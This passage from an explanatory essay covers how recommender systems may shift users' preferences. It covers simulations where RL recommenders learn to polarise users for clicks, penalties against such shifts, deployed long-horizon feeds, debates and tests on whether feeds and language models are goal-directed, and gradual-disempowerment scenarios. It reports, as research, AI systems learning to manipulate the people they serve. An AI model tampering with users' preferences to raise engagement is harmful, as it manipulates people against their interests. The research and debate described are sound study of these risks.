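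To test whether a system would exploit the path, the researchers simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They trained it with Q-learning on five made-up users. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other sources. When the system shows left-wing or right-wing users an article from the opposite side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rises, up to a limit of 0.75. The researchers based this simplified rule on studies that found exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

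The system's strategy for the two left-wing users had three stages. During roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed them mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it switched to right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. By the second half, they had moved further left, and the system showed them mainly left-wing articles. It did the reverse to right-wing users and left the centrist alone, since the simulation gave it no way to polarise that user. It also used the strategy on simulated users it had not been trained on.

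This could increase total clicks. Showing the strong left user eight right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones loses about 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks. If those eight articles raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the limit, the last 15 articles bring in 11.25 clicks instead of 6, a gain of 5.25.

But a much cruder strategy did about as well. It chose sources at random for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with whichever had drawn the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly led to the tampering strategy even though a less manipulative one would have earned a similar reward. But the result also suggests that a company could give up tampering without losing many clicks, at least in a setting like the simulated one. The researchers used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best strategy,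 but the deep-learning versions that a large platform would need have no such guarantee. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which strategy is best under its rules than about what a commercial system would learn.

### Predicting a shift and penalising it

If companies use long-horizon recommenders anyway, they could try to predict how a new one will change people before deploying it. Carroll and colleagues propose training a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's preferences and how they change, and engineers can then use it to simulate the same users with a different recommender. The records don't show preferences directly, so the method assumes a rule that links them to choices. The researchers found that their estimates remained fairly accurate when this rule was somewhat wrong.

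Predicting a change is not enough to judge whether it is bad. For that, Carroll and colleagues used two reference points that they considered fairly safe, without trying to define a bad change. These were the preferences a user started with and those the user would have developed with a random feed. They then asked how much a user with those preferences would have valued the items that people chose under the recommender. If a system has shifted people's tastes towards its own selections, those items will score poorly by the old tastes even though they score well by the new ones. Adding both reference scores to the training objective penalises the system for such shifts.

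They tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt whatever tastes the feed makes convenient. The simulation had regions of taste in which people choose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more by moving people there. These are the average total scores, with the penalty giving equal weight to all three measures:

| System | By the user's current tastes | By the original tastes | By the tastes a random feed would produce |
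|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one, but by the users' original preferences its selections would have been worthless on average. The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, which seems an understatement. The long-horizon system's engagement fell by 30 per cent, to below that of the unpenalised short-horizon system, and few companies would accept such a loss voluntarily.

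Calculating these scores requires knowing exactly how the simulated users change, which no company knows about real people. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring with the network's estimates, which ranked the systems correctly but overrated the worst one. That was a long-horizon system trained on the network's simulated users without a penalty, and its combined score was estimated at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The estimate for the penalised version was close, at 15.15 when the true figure was 15.52. An engineer using this method would have chosen correctly between two systems, but might have approved a bad one when deciding whether a single system was safe enough.

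These three papers' evidence for learned manipulation all comes from simulated users. Carroll and colleagues say that they designed their simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentives, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Why the influence remains when the incentive goes

Limiting recommenders to short-term planning, the simplest response, may not stop them from changing users' tastes. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-horizon system also moved users from their original tastes toward tastes similar to those the long-horizon system produced, though less strongly. The short-horizon system gained nothing from the change, which happened because users adapted to what they saw.

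The click example shows how a one-step system can also change its users. If the user's chance of clicking on the first provocative item were 0.6 instead of 0.4, a one-step system would choose that item immediately, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and the user would change just as much as before. Even with the original numbers, a one-step system can get the same result by accident, because recommenders often show a few items at random to learn about them. If each item has a one in a hundred chance of being a randomly chosen provocative one, about 63 per cent of users will have seen at least one within a hundred items. From then on they click on such items with probability 0.8, and once the system has learned this from its records, it will keep showing them. A long-horizon system would get there sooner, and it would choose the first provocative item for the sake of the later clicks.

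Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote. Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences does not prevent the change, and it differs from giving the system an incentive to keep preferences as they are. They often favour removing the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

Carroll and colleagues' penalty goes further, since it pulls people toward their old tastes or the tastes they would develop with a random feed. The researchers accept that it will sometimes penalise harmless changes. For example, someone who discovers a lasting love of jazz through a good recommendation has moved away from both reference points. A random feed is also an odd standard for how people would change naturally, as hardly anybody would choose one. Carroll and colleagues used it because they couldn't observe the standard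 they would have preferred, a person who could see all the available content and choose freely among it.

### How far deployed recommenders look ahead

Facebook was already using a long-horizon system before Russell's book appeared, though not to rank posts. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company used it to decide which push notifications to send. An older system had scored notifications by combining the predicted chances of a click and of a meaningful interaction, but it missed effects that showed up much later. The new one used reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of sending each notification and of dropping it. It received reward for the person's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. It sent a notification only if sending was worth sufficiently more than dropping it. It might therefore drop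 a notification that the person was sure to click on, if that person would have opened the app anyway.

Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity, and Facebook replaced the older system for some types of notification. A similar system for Facebook page managers learned from several weeks of data and raised daily, weekly and monthly activity.

Facebook's engineers also wrote a tool to check whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. It looks for a recorded feature that the system's actions change and that also predicts the reward. If there is none, a simpler one-step method is enough. This is close to the path that Kasirzadeh and Evans highlight as a danger, but the engineers look for it as a sign that reinforcement learning is worth using. The recorded features need not be as deep as political opinions, and a system that only decides when to send phone notifications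 has more scope to change habits than beliefs.

YouTube's experiments were closer to what Russell had in mind. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, tested on the homepage, that valued each video by the engagement it was expected to bring over the rest of the session. The homepage shows many videos at once, and there are far too many possible combinations to evaluate each one. The system therefore estimated the long-term value of each video separately and weighted it by the chance that the user would pick that video from the set. In live tests, it produced significantly more engagement than the short-horizon system.

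These experiments did not make long horizons the norm. Craig Boutilier, who had worked on the YouTube homepage system, and his colleagues still described most recommenders as short-sighted in 2023. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that recommenders in the industry commonly display whatever has the highest predicted chance of brief engagement. It describes an exception, an audio app that combined such a prediction with a forecast of how strong a listening habit the user would form with each item.

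Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian company VK, also write in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) that recommenders typically optimise for immediate feedback. They add that OneRec and OxygenREC, two deployed systems trained with reinforcement learning, learn to agree with an existing ranking model and do not optimise long-term reward. So a company's use of reinforcement learning does not show that its recommender optimises for long-term reward.

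Even so, several platforms were running long-horizon systems live by 2025. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on a video platform with 40 million users. Compared with a one-step system, a system that optimised for the whole session increased the number of videos watched by 8.85 per cent and views of at least ten seconds by 15.81 per cent. The Chinese video company Kuaishou trained a system on the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator, and tested it on a fifth of its short-video feed's users in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). The paper equates a retention gain of that size with millions of extra active users, but 0.02 per cent of even a billion people is 200,000.

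Pinterest, where people collect images of things like recipes and home decoration, has given the most detailed account of what it did. In a two-month test in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, the company trained one of its ranking models to predict whether people would return to images they had saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on such return visits rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent.

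A year later, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) described a broader system that Pinterest now uses in its home feed, related images, search and notifications. Pinterest's engineers first looked for behaviour that tends to precede a lasting increase in use. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, they compared the roughly 4 per cent who then became active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks with the rest. Unlike broad, shallow browsing, saving images and exploring a subject in depth were good signs. The engineers then trained the ranking models to predict such behaviour later in the session and included those predictions in the ranking score.

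The method accounts for later outcomes without using reinforcement learning. In the tests on search, related images and notifications, the comparison models predicted only immediate engagement, which suggests that this had been the norm there. On the home feed, one of the new rewards increased the number of weekly active users by about 0.1 per cent.

These companies measured viewing, saving and returning, but not why people came back more. A feed may bring people back because it has become more useful, formed a habit or altered their tastes, and a count of active users can't distinguish these causes. Most of the systems also optimize for results within a session or a few weeks, which is probably less time than it would take to change someone's politics.

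Pinterest's account also includes a practical version of the outer process that Krueger and colleagues warned about. Its engineers used an automatic search to set the weights in the ranking formula, and chose weights that improved measures linked to retention while leaving immediate engagement unchanged. Even if every model in the formula predicted only the next click, choosing weights this way could favour combinations that improve those measures by changing people. The danger is smaller than in the simulations, because the search adjusts a handful of weights, whereas population-based training copies entire models.

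Pinterest openly designed one of its new rewards to widen people's interests. It doubles the weight of training examples in which a user engaged with something unlike any of their established interests, because the engineers believe that people who find new uses for the site are more likely to stay. The share of weekly users who used the site for two or more purposes rose by 0.18 per cent. This recommender gains by changing its users, but the company chose the change, and it is the opposite of the one Russell feared. He assumed that narrower and more predictable people would be worth more to a platform. On a site for recipes and decorating ideas, people with deep interests in several subjects seem to be worth more, though this may well be different for political news.

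## 2020 to 2025: the dispute over whether such steering is goal-directed

Pinterest's engineers had a goal when they trained the site's feed to widen people's interests. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers disagreed about whether the feed itself had a goal too. The answer affects how to fix a harmful feed. A system that pursues an outcome may find another route to it if engineers block one, whereas a side effect usually disappears once they remove its cause.

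### The case for goals

People who call a feed goal-directed can point out that engineers have optimised it for an outcome and that it shows different things when its users change. They can also predict its behaviour fairly well by assuming it wants engagement.

The point about prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the *intentional stance* towards a system means treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, because this is the most effective way to predict and explain what it does. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Dennett applied the idea to people, animals and machines. Someone who sees a dog staring at unattended food can guess what will happen next without knowing how the dog's brain works. Similarly, someone who has just watched three videos about sourdough can expect more baking videos without knowing how the ranking model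 works.

Philosophers disagree about how much a successful prediction proves. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if it is useful to describe AI systems as agents, that is at least good evidence that they are agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that such descriptions can come from the observer's habits of interpretation rather than from anything in the system.

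The evidence that feeds are goal-directed is weaker than it looks. A feed can be optimised for an outcome without pursuing it, just as a key has no goal even though a locksmith filed it until it opened a lock. A feed that follows a user's changing tastes may be applying a fixed rule to new information, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room.

The argument from prediction depends on which goal one attributes to the feed. If the goal were to keep a user in the app as long as possible tonight, the feed might hold back an irresistible video until the user seemed about to leave. A short-horizon system would show that video immediately, because it scores each video only by the user's immediate response. Attributing a goal of engagement to such a system therefore helps predict the next video but not the rest of the evening.

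*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies the intentional stance. It measures how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is optimising a given outcome with some level of competence. Suppose a mouse must turn left or right, and turns towards the cheese nine times out of ten. A model that assumes the mouse is seeking the cheese fairly competently gives that turn a probability of 0.9, while a coin toss gives it 0.5. The gain in predictive accuracy is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always turned towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that turned at random would score 0.

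### Shah's objection and Kokotajlo's replies

In 2021 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, reviewed several widely read arguments for worrying about recommenders and found them unconvincing. One of these, Vendrov and Nixon's essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, argued that learning to make recommenders serve their users' values would help researchers do the same for much more powerful AI. Shah replied that the core problem with powerful AI is that it acts deliberately and makes plans in situations nobody has seen before. He argued that recommenders do not do this, so he expected few lessons to carry over.

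Shah's standard is much stricter than the intentional stance. A short-horizon ranker scores the candidates and sorts them. It does not calculate whether showing one post today will make another more attractive next week. His objection fits the long-horizon systems at Facebook and YouTube a little less well, because they estimate the value of later responses. However, they learn these estimates from past records and do not compose a plan for each user.

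Shah also doubted the evidence of harm. He repeated an interviewer's point that WhatsApp, a messaging app with no adverts or recommender, seemed to have bad effects too, which suggests the recommender may not be the cause. He wrote that an armchair theory about the effects of a technology used by billions of very different people is "only slightly better than a monkey throwing darts", and that he would let even medium-quality data override it. Another commenter argued that companies' incentive to train powerful reinforcement learning systems to hold people's attention was an obvious reason for concern. Shah answered that it was a reason to investigate the hypothesis, not to believe it, and that the data he had seen did not favour it. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their essay accepting that the evidence of concrete harm was weak and speculative, but said their main argument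 did not depend much on it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, took the opposite view of the burden of proof. He found some of the armchair theories plausible enough to believe until data contradicted them, although he was extremely uncertain. Shah then distinguished the claim that recommenders polarise people as a side effect of optimising for engagement from the claim that people might build tools expressly for persuasion or propaganda. He was confident that people could eventually build such tools if they tried. Kokotajlo replied that they might not disagree much, since he was worried about the tools and was not at all confident about the side effect either.

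They still disagreed about how likely the tools were to do serious damage. Shah said that for this to happen, people would have to be deliberately building persuasion technology, realise that AI helps with it, and build the AI version instead of getting it banned. That version would also have to work, and any AI built to counter it would have to fail. Kokotajlo thought people were already building such technology and using AI for it. He also thought current AI methods would be good at persuasion, though he admitted he had no hard evidence.

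Kokotajlo and Shah disagreed mainly about how well AI would defend people against propaganda. Kokotajlo expected the Chinese Communist Party, the Western left and the Western right each to build AI that fought propaganda but let its own side's through. He compared this to the internet, which had made facts easy to find without making public debate much more truthful. Shah thought more facts were the wrong remedy, because in his experience people disagree about values and standards of evidence. He thought an AI that could answer an opponent of vaccines in terms that person accepted might do far more good. He also suspected that human fact-checkers fall behind partly because people enjoy stirring up controversy more than checking facts, a problem AI would not have.

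A propaganda tool could be thoroughly goal-directed and still have no end of its own, because a government or party would have chosen the end. When a feed steers people as a side effect of maximizing engagement, perhaps no one chose that effect, but the feed isn't necessarily pursuing it either.

### What the causal test measures

An observer who only watches what a system does can mistake a lucky result for one the system pursued. Kenton and colleagues made this criticism of an earlier measure of agency, which could have counted the pipe-blocking rock in their example as an agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, if its actions had different effects.

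They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of reaching the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Going left now gets the cheese with probability 0.70. The mouse will switch to the left if it was going right to get the cheese, but not if it was going right out of habit.

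Another experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. The experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, it had cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

For a feed, the equivalent of moving the cheese might be that people start scrolling past angry posts they used to comment on. A frozen ranking model, one whose training has ended, keeps its old rule. It may show fewer angry posts to someone whose record now contains fewer comments, but only because the rule's input has changed, so it is not an agent by this definition. If engineers keep retraining the model, the next version will learn from the new records and rank angry posts lower. The model and its retraining loop together therefore meet the definition, and the outcome they pursue is people's immediate response.

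This does not show that the loop aims to change anyone's opinions. A test of that would keep people's immediate response to a post the same but prevent the post from affecting what they do later. In the example of ordinary and provocative items, a long-horizon system would then stop showing the provocative item first, whereas a one-step system would not change its first choice.

Kenton and colleagues found a less obvious case in a proposed safety measure. The measure would reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But engineers would probably train the model on past clicks, many of which people made after earlier recommendations had influenced them. If provocative posts led past users to click more, the model will predict more clicks from such posts. The recommender would then still adapt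 to how easily people can be influenced, even though its reward never depends directly on the real user's later clicks.

The test is hard to run on a real platform because nobody can change how millions of people respond to angry posts. A company could approximate it by retraining a copy of its model on altered records. A failure to adapt would be weaker evidence than a success. The proof that the method correctly identifies agents assumes that they respond optimally to every change, but a real system might pursue an outcome and have too little data to learn that the best way to achieve it had changed.

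### Facebook's change of 2018

A company that sets a feed's objective can adapt as well. In January 2018, Facebook announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that its News Feed would prioritize posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

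In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents that The Wall Street Journal had obtained to describe the change. Facebook measured success in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or message was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted these values depending on how the people knew each other. Without the multipliers, a holiday photo with 100 likes and two significant comments would score 160, while a divisive post with 10 likes and 20 significant comments would score 610.

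*People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reports that, by the end of January, recent changes to the feed had reduced use of the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about 5 per cent. When Facebook changed the score, the software changed with it and did nothing to protect viewing time, as one would expect of a system with no end of its own. Predictions based on the assumption that the feed wanted people's time would have started to fail.

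The documents also show a motive that Facebook had publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. Tests in August 2018 found that the new objective had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day.

Facebook was therefore goal-directed by the causal test. When its users began to behave differently, it changed its policy to recover what it was losing. Retraining alone could not have made this change. Models trained on the records of 2017 would have learned to predict fewer comments, but Facebook had to decide that a comment was worth thirty likes.

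Identifying the goal is harder. Kenton and colleagues note that their method's answer depends on which variables the diagram includes. If a diagram of Facebook ends with comments, the method would identify comments as the goal, but adding advertising revenue might show that comments were only a means to that revenue.

The change also had effects that Facebook had not announced as aims. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but that "you use what works". Much of the extra anger came from parties adapting to the feed.

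In April 2020 Zuckerberg considered a partial remedy. Part of the ranking score favoured posts that were likely to draw comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. Tests had shown that reducing this part of the score for civic and health content limited the spread of false posts. Facebook made that change, and Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but would not launch it if it materially reduced the interaction measure. This is fairly direct evidence that the company was pursuing that measure.

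The evidence that the change made politics angrier is weaker. The parties were describing their own conduct and had a strong reason to blame an algorithm for it. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over fifteen months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new objective existed. Facebook replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media.

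### Measuring goals in language models

Shah later helped to measure goal-directedness in language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a team that included him, wanted to separate a model's effort from its ability. A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, or may be able to and not try hard enough. They defined goal-directedness as

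(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

Researchers tested models on stacking simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of around 10 per cent. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could measure a single block as a separate task, and used this to calculate how tall its towers should be. As an invented example, suppose random towers averaged 15 cm and the model's abilities allowed 17 cm. If the model reached 16 cm, its score would be 0.5.

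Most models scored below 1. All of them measured less carefully when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are out of date for the models of late 2026. The method also covers only goals given in the prompt, so a high score would show that a model works hard at its user's task, not that it has an end of its own.

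Language models also make the distinction between frozen and retrained systems less clear. Kenton and colleagues point out that a person who is told that an action now has different consequences will adapt. The same may be true of a language model whose training has ended. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it picked up the now useless key in only 17 per cent of runs. By the causal test, the model picked up the key mostly to open the door, and it adapted without any retraining.

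The model did not adapt perfectly. In the maze without a door, 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another maze with two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key on one of them 67 per cent of the time. An observer who saw only these runs might conclude that the model liked keys. Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where it was and where the goal lay. Its moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence can help distinguish a system that does not pursue a goal from one that pursues it with a mistaken picture of where it is.

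In a maze, the researchers at least know which goal they assigned. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why goals are harder to infer in language models. An observer can usually guess an animal's drive, such as feeding or fleeing, and work out from its actions what it believes. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of them fit the same behaviour. Chatbot personas complicate this further because the agent might be the model or the character it plays.

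In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to avoid naming a single goal by asking whether a system's behaviour looks nearly optimal for many simple goals, each of which rewards only a few outcomes. They tested the idea in small artificial environments.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argued that a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits the system. One problem is how finely to describe the goal. A tennis player may play the same strokes whether the aim is to win or to win by a certain margin. Another problem is that agents respond to one another. If two mice race for the same cheese, neither one's behaviour makes sense without the other's, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions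 grows.

Both problems arise on a platform, where a feed might pursue comments, daily users or revenue, and where parties, publishers and the feed all adapt to each other. That is a good reason to distrust any claim to have found *the* goal of a feed. But narrower questions still have answers whether or not one calls the feed goal-directed, such as whether a retrained feed would keep promoting angry posts if people stopped commenting on them.

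### The four elements of manipulation

To forbid manipulation, a regulator needs to know more than whether a system has goals. Carroll and colleagues discuss four elements that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

Carroll and colleagues treat incentives as important for prevention but do not think an incentive amounts to manipulation, since a system may not act on it. Nor is an incentive necessary, since an untrained system could, with extremely low probability, manipulate someone by chance. In their sense, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about consciousness and does not excuse the designers. Ideally, one would check for intent by comparing what the system did with its alternatives, judged by its own model of the world.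 Researchers usually cannot read such a model out of a neural network, so Carroll and colleagues suggest that the causal test could help. If a system adjusts its behaviour in ways that maintain or increase its influence on a person, the influence is probably not accidental.

Influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them about this is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system, and a researcher's suggestion will lead some to agree that it changed them. An action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Some influence that bypasses deliberation is not clearly harmful. For example, making organ donation the default relies on people's inertia, but many would approve of the result.

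Facebook's 2018 change shows that some of the elements can be present without others. The company had an incentive to increase comments and intended to do so, but nothing in the reported documents suggests that it intended to make people angry. The influence was partly covert, because the company announced its general aim but not the point values, and its own researchers reported the harm.

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that intent is the wrong thing to look for on social media, because there is no good candidate for who or what has it. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions, and whether an algorithm can is even more controversial. It may also be that no single employee intended or even foresaw the outcome. Graff considers an alternative by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and colleagues, in which an influence counts as manipulation only if its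 tendency to affect people in that way helps explain why it happens. Suppose a feed shows a woman photographs of her friends at parties and then an advert for concert tickets, because this sequence has led similar people to click. That could be manipulation. A friend who happens to invite her to the same concert while she is feeling left out is not manipulating her, since he would have invited her anyway.

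This is close to the causal test, and Graff thinks it has the same practical problem, because it is often impossible to explain why a neural network chose a particular post. Graff would instead call an influence wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. A regulator could apply that standard without deciding whether feeds have goals. But the standard does not distinguish a careless system from one that would try to get around the regulator's remedy.

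### Losing control to systems without goals

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered whether people could lose control to AI that is neither an agent nor as generally capable as a person. An ideology might use AI to entrench itself so firmly that its followers could no longer change course. The AI systems would then be steering people towards disaster without having goals of their own. Kokotajlo thought this was unlikely. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve as well, so that people's collective ability to work out what is true would get worse, but not massively.

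One reader doubted that this was an AI takeover, suggesting that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became harder to leave, which would make it harder for people to cooperate against other dangers. Kokotajlo thought this was a good point and later called the subtitle a mistake. It also matters who has lost control. If a party uses persuasion tools to keep its hold on a country, most people have lost control but the party's leaders have not, and the tools serve an end that people chose.

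*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe by eroding people's influence over the main systems of society. This would not require anyone in charge, a sudden breakthrough or an openly hostile machine. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, which gives ordinary people some power over both. AI that does the work could take that power away. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which AI spreads through the economy, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. It classes the risk as unintentional and produced by many interacting systems. Facebook's 2018 change is a small example of how people can contribute to an outcome they fear. According to an internal report that Hagey and Horwitz quote, many political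 parties, including those that had shifted to negative posts, worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people steadily lose power. That assumption is questionable because data centres need investors, builders and paying customers, and people who are losing their livelihoods might vote to stop the process or have no money left to spend on its products. But companies and governments could go on buying from each other, and a country considering a halt might fear that its rivals would continue.

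A process without a goal should also be easier to correct, because it does not try to conceal what it does or prevent changes. Facebook's data scientists had identified the part of the score that spread false posts and had tested a remedy, and the software did nothing to prevent this. Zuckerberg held back the wider launch because it might reduce engagement. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for regulation and international coordination, which would have to change decisions like this one, since a company that accepted lower engagement on its own could lose users to one that did not.

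## 2020 to 2026: what happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Experiments can test how much a feed changes people more directly than whether it has a goal, which is a separate question. Facebook's early experiments with voting messages and emotional posts each lasted a week or less. From 2020, researchers ran longer experiments and asked people about their politics before and after. They often studied affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

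Some of these experiments greatly changed what people saw but found no change in their opinions, while others found small shifts. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams compared.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram with seventeen outside academics. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, a professor who monitored the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence.

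*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, which replaced the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed that shows the newest posts first. Adults who had accepted an invitation at the top of their feed were randomly assigned to keep the usual algorithm or get the chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December. They also answered up to five surveys.

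People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of what they saw, and posts with uncivil language fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. The chronological feed did not significantly change how polarised people were, how much they knew about politics or whether they voted.

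UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) describes two companion experiments that ran for the same three months. One removed everything that friends, groups and pages had reshared, which cut untrustworthy news sources from 6.2 to 2.5 per cent of the news in the feed. The other reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a detectable effect on polarisation.

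People spent more time with the algorithm, which is the effect its training rewards. It also showed them more posts from their own side and more insults, but fewer posts from untrustworthy sources. These changes look like side effects. Taking the algorithm away for three months did not make people less polarised, but they had already been using it for years, so the experiment can't rule out that the algorithm had polarised them earlier.

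Iyer lists other reasons for caution. Three months may be too short. People with the chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through a ranked one, so the algorithm may still have influenced them indirectly. Opinions are also hard to shift during a presidential campaign, and posts linking to political news made up only 3.9 per cent of what American adults saw on Facebook around the election.

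### A comparison that changed halfway through

A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to hold back false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these "break-glass" measures, so the people who kept "the usual algorithm" had in fact used a temporarily altered one for part of the experiment.

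Bagchi and colleagues estimated how much this mattered using a separate Meta dataset on how often users viewed links to more than a thousand news outlets. After the election, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent and stayed low until early March 2021.

In the original experiment, the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the chronological feed had 100 such posts, the algorithmic feed would have had about 59. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic figure by 24 per cent throughout, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, and the gap would shrink from 41 to 22 per cent. This calculation overcorrects, because the first forty of the experiment's ninety days came before the election. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a burst of election rumours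 could have distorted the estimate. Still, a good part of the algorithm's apparent advantage may have come from measures that Meta later withdrew.

The criticism applies less directly to the finding about attitudes. It means that the researchers compared a chronological feed with an unusually benign version of the algorithm, and a comparison with the ordinary version might have given a different result. But it might not have, since the companion experiments also altered people's feeds considerably without changing their opinions.

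The emergency measures are the clearest example in these studies of an owner choosing what feeds show, because Meta's managers wanted less of a certain kind of content and got it. Bagchi and colleagues cite internal documents and interviews in which some employees claimed that the company dropped the measures for the sake of growth. Nothing suggests that Meta introduced the measures to make the experiment's results more favorable to itself, but a company that knows it is being studied could do that, and outsiders would struggle to notice. The public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what they did.

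### A copy of YouTube

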